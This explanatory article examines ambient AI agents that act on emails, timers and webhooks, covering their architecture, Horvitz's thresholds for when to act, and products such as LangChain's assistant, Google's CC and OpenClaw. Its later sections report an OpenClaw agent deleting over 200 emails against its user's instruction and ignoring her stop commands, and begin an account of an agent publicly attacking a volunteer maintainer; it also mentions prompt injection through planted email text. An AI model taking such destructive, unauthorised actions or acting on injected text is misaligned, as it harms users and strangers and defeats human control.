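# Ambient AI agents that act without being asked, and who answers for them

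## How ambient agents differ from assistants that wait for a request

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a web browser, that works through a task in steps and chooses each step based on the last. Most agents start when a person types something. An AI system that works only after a person sends it a request is an *invoked assistant*. An *ambient agent* is an AI system that can start in response to an event or a timer, and that decides whether and how to act. The event that starts an ambient agent is its *trigger*, which may be a new message, a web page or a scheduled time. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, uses "ambient" for agents that respond to streams of events; companies that sell them to the public more often say "always-on" or "proactive".

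### One email, handled twice

Suppose the owner of a bakery has a meeting with her flour supplier on Thursday at ten. On Tuesday evening the supplier emails to say he can no longer meet on Thursday and proposes Friday at three. His email also mentions an unpaid invoice and a price rise next month.

With an invoked assistant, the baker reads the email herself and types a request to accept the new time and move the meeting. The assistant writes a short reply, changes the calendar entry and reports back. With an ambient agent, the work starts when the email arrives, while she is at dinner. The agent reads the message, checks her calendar and finds that Friday at three is free. It can then do nothing, tell her about the email, draft a reply, or accept the new time and move the meeting.

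Unlike the supplier's email, her typed request was evidence of what she wanted. An agent acting on the email may not know that she has a school run on Friday at three that she never writes down, or that she hopes to drop this supplier and would welcome a cancelled meeting. Her request also limited the task to moving the meeting, which does not include paying the invoice or agreeing to the price rise, though the email mentions both. And because she was at her screen when she made the request, she would notice a wrong date within seconds and could correct it before the supplier relied on it.

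Invoked assistants do not always have the evidence, limits and observer that can come with a request. A request can be vague, and the person who made it can walk away. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) cites internal tests in which an Anthropic model wrote code for more than thirty hours, longer than anyone would sit and watch. If someone typed the task, such an agent is still an invoked assistant, with the evidence and limits but no observer.

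Ambient agents usually have some instruction to follow. A baker may have written "keep my calendar in order" when she set hers up three weeks ago. If the agent now acts on a supplier's email, it is relying on an instruction she wrote before that email existed. She agreed to a whole class of actions, most of which she had not pictured.

Also, in the ambient case, the supplier's words started the work instead of the baker's, and the supplier has his own reasons for preferring Friday. A dishonest sender could go further and plant text that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction, a problem called *prompt injection*.

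### Asleep most of the day

William Hu's *Building always-on agents* (Anthropic, 2026), a guide for companies that want to build their own, describes how these systems work. The agent seems always on to the user, but it spends most of its time asleep. An event wakes it, and it completes its task, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. Hu calls this a *run*. Each run takes place inside a session, the transcript of messages and tool calls. The model thinks and uses tools in the same loop as in other agents, but the software around that loop is different.

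Developers let ambient agents sleep between tasks mostly to save money. Baeke (2026), in *Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day*, describes a home-made platform whose assistants feel permanently available but are awake for only a few minutes a day. Keeping a computer running for each assistant would mean paying around the clock for something that waits 99% of the time. *Long-running agents*, a guide for programmers from the hosting company Cloudflare, gives the example of ten thousand agents that are each active 1% of the time and so need computing power for only about a hundred at any moment.

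This means the agent has not been monitoring the baker's week. When the supplier's email arrives, software starts the agent and loads any notes saved from earlier runs. Beyond those notes, the agent has only the information it chooses to look up.

### Five parts and what each one decides

Anthropic's guide divides the surrounding software into five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

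The event inbox controls which events reach the agent. In the simplest version that Anthropic describes, a handler writes each event to a durable list, usually a database table, and a background worker reads from the list. Letting every source call the agent directly would be simpler, but then two events that arrive together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. If the supplier writes again two minutes later to say that he meant four o'clock, competing runs might accept both times. A worker that takes the messages in turn can at least find the first reply before it answers the second. The inbox is also where someone chooses who can wake the agent. On Cloudflare's platform, the possible sources include web requests, calls from other agents, stored alarms and incoming email, and anyone who has the address can send an email.

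A timer can wake an agent even when nothing has arrived. Cloudflare's sample agent, a project manager, checks deadlines at nine every morning and looks at progress every thirty minutes. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) reports that Anthropic added scheduled runs to its hosted agents in June 2026. When Anthropic opened a waiting list for its personal agent Claude Duet in October, it conceded that the preview version could miss new items between background checks, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic推出个人智能体*. A timer also gives the agent even less evidence of what the user wants than an email does, because the time of day doesn't show whether anything needs doing.

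An ambient agent's later runs can depend on what it saved from earlier ones. On Cloudflare's platform, anything the programmer has not written to storage disappears when the agent goes to sleep, so someone has to choose what to keep. What the agent keeps can also mislead it. Osmani warns of "memory drift", in which an agent picks up a shortcut from a few unusual interactions and then applies it broadly. Suppose the baker agreed to three changed meetings during a quiet August. A saved note that she accepts new times could lead a later run to accept a fourth change without asking, as if she had given it permission.

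Permissions determine which actions the software allows. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* explains that users of the company's apps can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, a user might always let Claude read the calendar but require approval for other actions. "Always allow" creates a *standing permission*, which is access or authority that someone grants once and the agent uses for many later actions. "Needs approval" creates an *approval gate*, a point at which software stops the agent until a person accepts, edits or rejects the proposed action. An agent can wait at a gate for hours using almost no resources, but people are less reliable. Osmani complains that in most such systems the notification gets buried while circumstances change. By the time the baker taps "accept", the supplier may have given the Friday slot at three to somebody else.

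Some engineers doubt that a person should be the one to approve an agent's actions. Lee Robinson of SpaceX told a Stanford class that AI models usually review commands better than people do in a blind comparison, according to 赵 in *AI时代，每个新产品“不做Agent入口，就沦为其他Agent的数据”*. That may well hold for computer commands, where a reviewer can work out whether a line of code will delete files. It is harder to apply to the baker's Friday, because the missing fact, the school run, is in her head, where no reviewing model can look it up.

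The outbox determines how the agent's work reaches the user. The baker might get a message at once, a line in tomorrow's summary, or an entry in a log she never opens. Robinson described agents that try the cheapest or most reliable option first, searching old conversations, then the web, and disturb the user only when everything else has failed. This interrupts her less often but also gives her fewer chances to say no.

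### Watching, suggesting and acting

A "proactive" agent may watch, suggest or act, and a user who welcomes one of these may not want the others. An agent is *watching* when it reads what comes in and produces nothing that anyone sees. It is *suggesting* when it shows the user something, such as an alert, a question or a draft. It is *acting* when it changes something beyond its own notes, such as when it sends a reply, moves a meeting or pays an invoice. *Profoundly Proactive*, by the investor and blogger Siegler (2026), describes current products that do all three. They monitor inboxes and calendars, work out what to nudge the user about, and sometimes propose an action. Many early adopters already let some tasks run automatically.

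The mistakes also differ depending on whether an agent watches, suggests or acts. If the baker's agent only watches, and wrongly files the supplier's email as unimportant, she turns up on Thursday and finds nobody there. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of such errors when it said that Duet may misjudge how urgent a message is. Suggestions take attention, and Siegler expects people to switch off a service that nudges too often or seems "creepy" because of what it knows. Actions affect other people. Once the agent has accepted Friday at three, the supplier plans around it, and undoing the mistake takes a second email and perhaps an apology.

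*When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An's survey of research on always-on assistants, treats the signals an agent picks up, the decision it makes and the action it takes as separate layers, which is close to the division here. It proposes that an agent should intervene if and only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. This rule suits suggestions well but seems incomplete for actions, since an agent that quietly accepts a meeting on Friday at three interrupts nobody and can still be wrong. Some of the research An covers accounts for other costs, including false alarms and breaches of social norms, but An found no work that combines them.

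In software, the step from suggesting to acting can be very small. A draft reply is a suggestion as long as somebody has to press "send". If the baker later switches that action to "always allow", the agent sends its draft straight to the supplier.

### Who is involved, and what they agreed to

The baker is the *user*. The *developer* is the company that trains the model, and the *deployer* is the company or person that builds the model into a product or starts the agent. One party can hold several of these roles. Anthropic is both developer and deployer of Claude Duet, but another company that builds an agent on Anthropic's model for its own customers is the deployer of that agent. Baeke, who built a platform and uses it, is both deployer and user.

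The supplier is a *third party*, someone the agent affects who never agreed to use it. The agent affects him first by reading what he wrote and again if it writes back. Kgomo describes being a third party in *When the Senders Are Machines*. On 8 September 2026, Kgomo received an email from "Christopher", who disclosed being an AI agent on a service called iLands. The email criticised how Kgomo was presenting a publishing tool and offered a short memo on the subject. Despite the disclosure, Kgomo could not tell whether a person had used software to contact him or software had contacted him on someone's behalf. He also did not know who would take responsibility for the exchange if he answered.

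The baker's own position depends on the difference between access and authority. *Access* is the agent's ability to get at data, such as by opening her mailbox and reading the supplier's email. *Authority* is her agreement that the agent may do a particular kind of thing for her, such as committing her to a new time. The two are easy to confuse because people often grant both in the same few taps. If she connected her email and calendar to get a summary each morning, she gave the agent access to everything it needs to reschedule the meeting, but she did not necessarily authorise it to do so.

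Software can enforce part of this difference. *Read-only access* lets an agent look at data without changing it or sending anything. OpenAI's dots use tools of this kind for background research, according to *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026). Other safeguards protect the keys to a user's accounts. The hosted agents that Tech Times describes never see these keys in plain text, which makes the keys harder to steal but does not determine what the agent may do once an account is open. No setting can fully record what the baker had in mind when she agreed, so liability rules may have to fill that gap when something goes wrong.

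### How common they had become by late 2026

Personal agents of this kind reached the general public within a few months. The Economist's *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026) said in October that their era "may at last have arrived". The main products were Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Claude Duet, xAI's Grok Bot, Microsoft's Copilot and an assistant from the start-up Instinct. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) adds OpenClaw, Hermes and Google's Gemini Spark. In China, Alibaba was taking applications to try Qwen Go, and Tencent was developing an assistant.

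Anthropic credits the revival of ambient agents to falling costs and to models that are better at judging when to check in with the user. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5. The claim about judgment is harder to check than the cost figure, and it comes from a company that sells the models.

王's *AI个人助理应该多主动？* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October that Muse had gained ten million users in a little over forty days. By the end of September, one tracking site had listed 122 AI assistants, according to 鲍's *“个人AI代理”凭什么收费？*, though that count includes workflow tools for businesses, some of which may not be ambient agents in the sense used here. Neither number shows how many people let an agent act for them and how many only let it watch or suggest. Siegler, who is enthusiastic about the products, thinks most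 people still have no idea what to do with them.

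## Email assistants from LookOut to LangChain: deciding when to act

Software that read people's email and offered help unasked existed long before Muse or Claude Duet. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype for the Outlook email program. LookOut examined each message the user opened and helped add a meeting to the calendar if the user seemed to want that. Horvitz also set out a mathematical rule for when such software should act. In spring 2026, Mutlu was still teaching this rule to interaction design students as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

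### LookOut's three options

LookOut barely counts as an ambient agent. It started without being asked, but only when the user opened a message, so the user was always at the screen at that moment.

If the baker had opened her supplier's email with LookOut running, the program would first have estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It made this estimate with a classifier, a program that sorts texts by their wording, which Horvitz's team had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was low, LookOut would have done nothing, though she could still have called it up by clicking an icon. If it was high, LookOut would have opened her calendar and filled in an appointment for Friday at three, which she could have corrected and saved. If it was in between, LookOut would have asked her whether she wanted help.

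In one mode, an animated character appeared and asked the question aloud, and the user could answer "sure" or "go away". If the user didn't answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler.

LookOut also did less when it had less information. If the supplier had proposed only "later in the week", LookOut would have opened the calendar at that week and left the rest to her. Even when it guessed the wrong day, it usually took her close to the right one in the calendar.

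Users could keep LookOut in manual mode and turn on a red check mark that appeared whenever the program would have acted. Hovering over the icon showed what it would have done. A cautious user could compare those marks with what she wanted for a week before letting LookOut open anything. This seems to me a better basis for agreement than a permissions screen, because she would have seen the agent's guesses about her own mail.

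### The probability at which acting pays off

Horvitz's rule starts from four outcomes. The software either acts or waits, and in each case the user either wants the action or doesn't. Each outcome gets a *utility*, a number for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of each choice is the average of its two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

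EU(act) = *p* × U(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × U(act, unwanted)

EU(wait) = *p* × U(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × U(wait, unwanted)

The software should act when EU(act) is larger than EU(wait). Both are straight lines when plotted against *p*, and they cross at one probability, which Horvitz calls *p\**. Acting is better than waiting only when *p* is above *p\**.

Simple numbers make the threshold easy to find. Let a wanted action be worth 1, let waiting be worth 0 whatever the user wants, and let an unwanted action cost *L*. Then EU(wait) is 0, and EU(act) is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. The two are equal when

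*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* = 0, so *p*(1 + *L*) = *L*, and *p\** = *L* / (1 + *L*).

(Horvitz puts his utilities on a scale from zero to one, but stretching or shifting the scale does not move the threshold.)

*L* is the number of useful actions that one unwanted action cancels out. An unwanted draft wastes a few seconds of the baker's time, so perhaps four of them use up the time that one good draft saves. That makes *L* 0.25 and the threshold 0.2, so the agent should write a draft even if she probably won't use it. A reply sent to the supplier is harder to take back. If one wrong reply cancels out nine right ones, *L* is 9 and the threshold is 0.9. For deleting an email, *L* might be 99 and the threshold 0.99. These values are illustrative and nobody has measured them, and 99 may be too low for some deletions, such as an OpenClaw agent's deletion of a user's inbox.

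Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the baker would accept Friday at three. At that confidence, it should draft the acceptance but not send it, because sending an unwanted acceptance would do more harm than drafting one.

The threshold also depends on the moment. Horvitz says an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and a missed action does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. Suppose the supplier will give the Friday slot away tonight, and losing it would do the baker 5 units of harm. The threshold becomes *L* / (1 + *L* + 5), which for a sent reply is 9/15, or 0.6, so at 80% the agent should now send the reply. Holding back is therefore not always the cautious choice. But an agent that overestimates urgency will act too readily, and a supplier who wants a quick yes can encourage this by writing "urgent"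 in the subject line.

Horvitz asks whether an action has greater expected value for the user, so trouble for the supplier counts only if it also affects the baker. That was acceptable for LookOut, whose mistakes mostly stayed on the user's own screen, but it isn't for an agent that writes to other people. Whoever chooses *L* for such an agent is also deciding how much of a nuisance it may be to strangers.

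The other feature is that users could make that choice themselves. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the thresholds directly. Horvitz adds that anyone who sets a threshold has implicitly judged the benefits and drawbacks. So a company that ships an agent with no such setting has made that judgment for all its users.

### When asking is better than acting

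Asking the user adds a third line to Horvitz's graph. A question is slightly worse than acting if she wants the action, but usually much better than acting if she doesn't. This gives two thresholds. The agent stays silent below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

The same numbers show how wide that range is. Suppose each question burdens the user by an amount *c*, whatever she answers, and that she always answers correctly. Asking is then worth *p* − *c*, because she gets the benefit of every wanted action but bears the burden of every question. Asking is better than staying silent when *p* is above *c*. Acting without asking is better than asking only when (1 − *p*)*L*, the expected damage from acting wrongly, is smaller than *c*, which happens when *p* is above 1 − *c*/*L*.

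If a question carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent should ask before sending a reply when the probability that the user wants it sent is between 0.1 and about 0.99. Without the option of asking, it could send at 0.9. The threshold is higher with that option because the alternative to sending is a question with a small penalty rather than silence. For a draft, the same question is worth asking only between 0.1 and 0.6. If a question and an unwanted draft each carry a penalty of 0.25, asking whether to write a draft is never worthwhile, and the agent should either write it or leave the email alone.

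This is a fairly good argument for the design that most email products have since adopted, where the agent drafts freely but asks before sending. But it relies on assumptions that suited LookOut better than its successors. LookOut's user was already looking at the message, so she could answer a question with a word. The baker is at dinner when the supplier's email arrives, so a question either interrupts her meal or waits until morning. The arithmetic also depends on her thinking before she answers, and people often approve without checking.

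Horvitz timed LookOut's offers of help carefully, even though the user was already at the screen. His team recorded how long people spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that this delay grew with the length of the message, then levelled off. LookOut waited a similar time before making an offer, usually a matter of seconds, and could learn an individual's pace by observing them. Google times Daily Brief, a summary in its Gemini app, much less finely. It generates the summary once each morning and has offered no setting to change the time.

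### Ten emails out of two hundred

Even an agent with sensible thresholds can do badly if most of the emails it handles need no action. Suppose the baker receives 200 emails a day, of which 10 need something done. Her agent catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly acts on 5% of the other 190, so it acts correctly 9 times a day and wrongly 9.5 times. Slightly more than half of its actions are unwanted, despite the low error rate, because emails that need no action outnumber the rest by nineteen to one.

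What this means for her depends on what the agent does when it intervenes.

| Action | Cost of an unwanted action (*L*) | Threshold | Net value of a day's 9 right and 9.5 wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a draft | 0.25 | 0.2 | +6.6 |
| Send a reply | 9 | 0.9 | −76.5 |
| Delete an email | 99 | 0.99 | −931.5 |

The agent is well worth using to write drafts, because about 49% of its interventions are right and drafts require only 20%. If the baker lets the same agent send replies, one day's mistakes outweigh more than a week of its successes. To be right 90% of the time while still catching 9 emails a day, it could make only one mistake a day, or act wrongly on about 0.5% of the remaining mail. For deletions, it could make only one mistake every eleven days.

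Strictly, the threshold applies to each email, not to the day's average, so an agent that can tell its confident cases from its doubtful ones could safely send a few replies and leave the rest as drafts. This requires probabilities that stay accurate in a real inbox, and the usual tests can hide the fact that they don't. On a test of 100 emails that need action and 100 that don't, the same agent would act correctly 90 times and wrongly 5 times, and its developer could report that 95% of its actions were correct.

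LookOut's training messages had this even split. A classifier trained on such a mix tends to overestimate how many messages in an ordinary inbox concern scheduling, unless someone corrects for it. LookOut had a partial remedy because it kept collecting examples from the user's own mail.

False alarms of this kind also occur in current products. A reviewer for Android Authority complained that Google's Daily Brief kept raising emails the reviewer had ignored on purpose, such as requests to review account sign-ins. Two days in a row, it also urged the reviewer to further explore a phone they were already testing. These suggestions were only briefly irritating, but an agent that acted on them would have been much more of a nuisance.

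### What LangChain's assistant does with an email

LangChain released its email assistant in January 2025 as a free hosted service and as open-source code. *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025) presented it as a first example of an ambient agent, one that interrupts the user only for important opportunities or feedback. Unlike LookOut, it could run without anyone opening a message, because LangChain's platform can start an agent on a timer.

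Setting it up took a few minutes. According to the user guide, LangChain's *AI Email Assistant*, the user wrote some background about themselves and instructions on how to respond, then gave the assistant access to a Google account. The guide called this "hiring" the assistant and warned that it was a prototype that LangChain might stop running.

The assistant first sorted each email as "ignore", "notify" or "respond". It marked ignored emails as read, told the user about "notify" emails without drafting anything, and tried to write replies to "respond" emails. If the baker had used it, the supplier's message would presumably have gone into "respond". The assistant could then have checked her calendar without asking, but it would have needed her approval to send a reply or create an event.

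Chase describes three patterns for involving the user. In the *notify* pattern, the agent flags something it cannot act on. His example is a document that needs a signature. In the *question* pattern, the agent has started work but needs information, such as whether Chase wants to attend a conference. In the *review* pattern, it has prepared an action that the developer considers risky enough to need a person's consent, such as sending an email. The user can approve the draft, edit it or explain what to change. These patterns don't match the three sorting categories exactly, since an email in the "respond" category can lead to a question, a review or both.

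The question pattern helps only if the agent detects that it is missing information. A conference invitation plainly depends on the user's preference, so the agent has a clear reason to ask. But the baker's Friday slot looks free, so the agent would write a confident draft without asking and leave her to catch the clash with the school run.

LangChain's later teaching materials implement these patterns in code. In workshop code reproduced by Wu (2025) in *LangChain Interrupt Conference*, the program sorts an email, then pauses and shows the user a copy. The user can ignore or respond to the notification, but the program disables "edit" and "accept" because the agent has not proposed anything. LangChain's open-source course *agents from scratch* adds approval steps for specific actions, such as sending email and scheduling meetings.

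The course builds its assistant in stages. The basic version sorts and answers mail, a later one adds human approval, and another adds memory. All of these use mock email and calendar tools. The version that connects to a real Gmail account includes both approval and memory, but approval is still a separate layer. A deployer can leave it out, and the model will still sort mail and draft replies.

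No gate covers the "ignore" category, and that seems to be the weakest point of the design, because marking an email as read changes the mailbox. If the assistant files the supplier's message as noise, the email no longer stands out as unread when the baker next opens her inbox, and she may be worse off than if she had no agent. The agent in the example of 200 emails misses one important message a day. If it marks that message as read, the baker has to go looking for the mistake to find it.

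Chase seems aware of this. He jokes that if he has ignored someone, "it's definitely the AI agent's fault". The person he ignored would not accept that excuse, and could not tell whether the agent had filed the email away or Chase had chosen not to answer it.

Everything else waits for the user in what LangChain calls the Agent Inbox. Chase's team started with Slack, the workplace messaging service, because they were already using it, but unanswered requests piled up and got hard to find. They replaced it with a separate page that lists every open item between the user and the agent, modelled partly on an email inbox and partly on customer-support ticket systems. At launch it sorted items by time, not priority, so a question about a slot that expires tonight could sit below one about a conference in May.

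LangChain's framework saves the agent's state after each step, so the agent can resume where it stopped once the user answers. According to later LangChain documentation, the user can answer the agent's questions directly, as well as approve, edit or reject its actions.

Chase argues that gates like these lower the stakes enough for companies to release agents at all, and that with them "you can be sure that no errant email will get sent". The gate ensures that no email goes out without a click, but the person clicking can still approve an errant one.

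In Horvitz's terms, requiring approval for every outgoing email sets a threshold that no probability can reach, as if a wrong email always did enormously more harm than asking the user a question. That can't be true of every short reply such as "thanks, got it", but LangChain's rule is simple and doesn't depend on the model being right about its own confidence. The sorting step returns a category instead of a probability, so the baker can't set a numerical threshold of her own. She can move the line between "ignore" and "notify" only by rewriting her instructions, for instance by asking to see anything from a supplier.

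### Learning from corrections

LookOut learned from what its user did. If she opened the calendar soon after reading a message, the program saved the message as an example about scheduling. Otherwise, it saved the message as irrelevant. At intervals she could set, it retrained its classifier on these examples and adjusted its timing.

LangChain's assistant learns from people's answers at its gates. Chase considers this one of the main reasons to have gates, since an agent needs feedback to fit its user better. In *agents from scratch*, the version with memory stores the preferences it learns so that later runs can use them. If the baker changes "Dear Mr Novak" to "Hi Jan" in a draft, the agent might save a note that she prefers informal greetings and write the next one that way without asking.

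Edits give the agent much richer information than LookOut had, but they can be hard to interpret. The baker may have changed the greeting because she has known Jan for years, in which case the agent should not use the same greeting with her bank. If she moves a proposed meeting from Friday at three to Monday without saying why, the agent cannot tell whether she dislikes Fridays, picks up her children at three or wants to keep this supplier waiting. LangChain lets users give feedback in words as well as by editing, and a sentence of explanation is probably as useful as a dozen unexplained edits.

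LangChain's assistant also has less chance than LookOut to learn from the messages it misses. LookOut's user read every message herself, so when the program missed one about a meeting, she opened the calendar by hand, and that served as a correction. LangChain's assistant gets corrections on the emails it brings to the user. When it wrongly ignores one, she sees no draft or question to correct, unless she comes across the email herself. The agent could get better at writing replies while still missing the same kind of message. A user could check for this by occasionally reading a day's ignored mail, but avoiding that work was a large part of the reason for getting an assistant.

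LangChain has since gone further in this direction with its current template for such an agent, *Executive Assistant*, which "silently handles noise", acts on meeting requests and adds calendar reminders for deadlines in emails. It remembers preferences between sessions, including rules about what to ignore. If this memory drifts, the agent could hide mail long after the user has forgotten dismissing a few newsletters.

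### What Google's CC does unprompted

Google was more cautious with CC, an experimental agent that Google (2025) announced in December 2025. CC connects to a user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive and sends a morning email called "Your Day Ahead", which summarises appointments, tasks and updates. According to the sign-up page, Google Labs' *CC*, the agent may prepare email drafts without a request and include them in the briefing, but it creates calendar events only when the user asks and does not add other people to them.

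According to the FAQ on Google Labs' *CC* site, CC also cannot email anyone but its own user, and if someone adds it to a group conversation, it replies to that user privately. This is a stronger protection than an approval gate because it does not rely on anyone paying attention. If the supplier planted an instruction in his email, he might distort the baker's briefing, but he could not get CC to send her price list to a competitor.

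People who signed up for CC therefore let it read their whole mailbox but do almost nothing except write to them. If the baker sends one of its drafts with the wrong date, the supplier will ring her, because the email came from her. Google warns on its page that CC can make mistakes and that its responses don't reflect the company's views. CC can also retain emails longer than users expect. Deleting an email from Gmail does not automatically remove it from CC's memory, and users have to disconnect from the service to clear that memory completely.

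The morning briefing later became the Daily Brief in Gemini. Droid Life (2026) reported in September that Google was extending it from paying subscribers to everyone else. It is free in the United States, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*. It lists urgent items, dated items and longer-term goals with suggested next steps, and the user can mark an item as complete or start a chat about it. The agent runs automatically every morning but only produces the list. The user has to start anything further, such as answering the supplier.

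Shane (2026) announced in *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* on 17 September 2026 that CC had become an agent for households. This version has its own Google account. Up to six people can share things with that account, as they would with a friend's, and CC sees only what they share. They can forward a single email or photo, or have every message from a particular sender, such as a school, sent to it automatically.

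The family version of CC has less access than the original but does more with it. According to *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family's unpaid intern* (Oberoi, 2026), CC picks out dates and tasks from whatever the family has shared and adds them to a shared calendar or task list. It can also fill in permission slips and registration forms, asking for any details it doesn't have, but it does not submit forms or make payments on its own. Google also says that CC answers only members of the group and takes no outside action without permission (Blake, 2026, *Google Turns CC Into a Family AI Agent*).

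Submitting a form differs from filling it in as much as sending an email differs from drafting it. A parent can correct a wrong answer on a form in a minute, but a submitted form may enrol a child in the wrong swimming class. Calendar entries are less clear-cut. Nine months earlier, CC added events only on request, and now a shared email from the school can be enough. An entry is easy to delete, which suggests a low *L*, but only if someone notices that it is wrong. The person about to send a draft can spot a mistake in it, whereas a wrong time in the family calendar may go unnoticed until a parent arrives at an empty football pitch. Google's daily briefing should help catch some of these errors, since it sets out who needs to be where and, as Lilly (2026) notes in *Google Gives Families Their Own AI Agent To Manage Daily Chaos*, lists the tasks completed the day before.

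Sharing emails by sender gives a family a clearer idea of what it has agreed to than sharing a whole mailbox does. It could also help with the baker's Friday, because her husband might share the school's emails, which would put the three o'clock pick-up in the calendar when she never does. But if one parent chooses to forward everything from the school, that includes messages the school has not yet written, some of them about other people's children. The teacher who writes them has not agreed to this and may not know that an agent is reading them.

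## OpenClaw: a deleted inbox and an unrequested public attack

Google built CC so that it could email only its user. OpenClaw, a free program that people install themselves, has far fewer limits. On a personal computer, it can by default reach all the files, passwords and services on the machine, according to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it as Warelay in November 2025 and renamed it four times in ten weeks, the last time to OpenClaw on 30 January 2026.

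The engineer Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that hundreds of thousands of personal computers had OpenClaw by the middle of February. Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, but that figure is a poor measure of how many were acting on their own. 404 Media saw a huge amount of plainly human activity on the site, and an early Tsinghua University study cited by Shambaugh put the human share at 54%.

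### What wakes OpenClaw

OpenClaw uses a model that the user chooses rather than one of its own. Its central program, the *gateway*, runs continuously on the user's machine and connects that model to chat apps, tools, saved notes and a scheduler. The simplest trigger is a chat message, from the user or from anyone else who can write in the same channel.

The *heartbeat* runs the agent without a message. By default, the gateway prompts the model every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, to work through a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed code, which the gateway discards, so the user sees nothing. Otherwise the agent can answer an email, run a script or message the user.

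Users can also set exact times, such as seven every morning. OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)* explains that the gateway, not the model, stores these schedules, so they survive a restart. A scheduled job can join the agent's main conversation at the next heartbeat or run in a separate session. According to *Scheduled tasks*, a later version of the documentation, users can have the results sent to a chat, to another web service or nowhere, in which case an agent can work every night without reporting to anyone.

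The remaining triggers come from outside. A *webhook* is a message that one web service sends to another when something happens, such as a payment or a comment on code. According to VibeClaw's unofficial guide, *Automation & Cron*, OpenClaw can receive webhooks and start work when a new email reaches a Gmail inbox. If the baker had set this up, her supplier's message would have started an agent with access to her whole computer.

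The agent's personality and standing instructions are in plain text files, including one called SOUL.md. The gateway adds these files to the model's input on every turn, and the agent can edit them.

### More than 200 emails

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to get AI systems to do what people want. She tried OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks and came to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then connected it to her larger, real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026).

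The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot of the chat, in which the agent runs one command after another. One command, which the agent labelled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash everything from before 15 February that was not already on the agent's keep list. At six in the evening Yue asked what was going on. She then typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", none of which worked, according to HackerNoon, which dates her post to 22 February. She could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it, "like I was defusing a bomb", and killed its processes.

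Gizmodo reported that the agent had deleted her entire inbox, but she seems to have lost only part of it, given the count of 200 and the list of messages to keep. An AI incident database entry, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), describes a malfunction in which the agent "ignored her commands". That may be fair for the messages she typed during the deletion, but it is probably wrong for her original instruction, which the agent may no longer have had by then.

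### How an instruction drops out of a session

A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. In a long session, the window has to hold the user's messages, the model's replies and the output of every tool, including any emails the agent has read. When the window is nearly full, the software replaces the older part of the session with a summary, a process called *context compaction*. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says this caused the agent to lose Yue's instruction.

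A example with made-up numbers shows why the problem didn't appear in the test inbox. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word) and each email takes up 500. A test inbox of 100 emails uses 50,000 tokens, so the instruction stays in the window word for word, however many weeks the test runs. A real inbox of 2,000 emails uses a million, so the software has to compact the session at least four times. If each summary has a 90% chance of preserving "don't action until I tell you to", the chance that the instruction survives four summaries is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The agent would therefore lose it in about one session in three.

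A summary is also more likely to keep Yue's request to sort the inbox than her condition that the agent wait for her. Sorting comes up in every step the agent takes, so any summary will include it, while the condition appears only once, at the start. 3DTested describes the result as an agent that only vaguely remembered the order but went on with its main task.

OpenClaw had a partial remedy. Before compaction, the software prompts the agent to save important information to its memory files, but the model has to judge what is important. Whatever it writes in MEMORY.md effectively survives. Yue's agent did edit that file, but only after the emails were gone. Commenters suggested a larger context window, which would only postpone the problem, or a second OpenClaw to monitor the first.

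An instruction in a chat is much weaker than an approval gate, though a user may not notice the difference for weeks. A gate on deletions would have worked regardless of what the model remembered, and read-only access would have been enough because the agent only had to suggest deletions. Her typed commands to stop the agent had the same weakness as the instruction because they had to go through the model, whereas killing the process bypassed it.

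Yue seems to have started this task herself, so strictly speaking her agent was an invoked assistant. Ambient agents are more prone to the same fault because they rely on older instructions.

Yue could have prevented the loss by granting the agent less access, and OpenClaw's developers could have prevented it by adding a check before mass deletion. The agent was clearly Yue's. She stopped it, and she was also responsible for restoring any messages from the trash.

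### MJ Rathbun and the matplotlib maintainer

Eleven days before Yue's post, another OpenClaw agent had publicly attacked a stranger, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. On 10 February the agent, using the account crabby-rathbun and the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a change meant to make the code slightly faster. According to Malik's *When AI Fights Back*, a maintainer closed the request forty minutes later.

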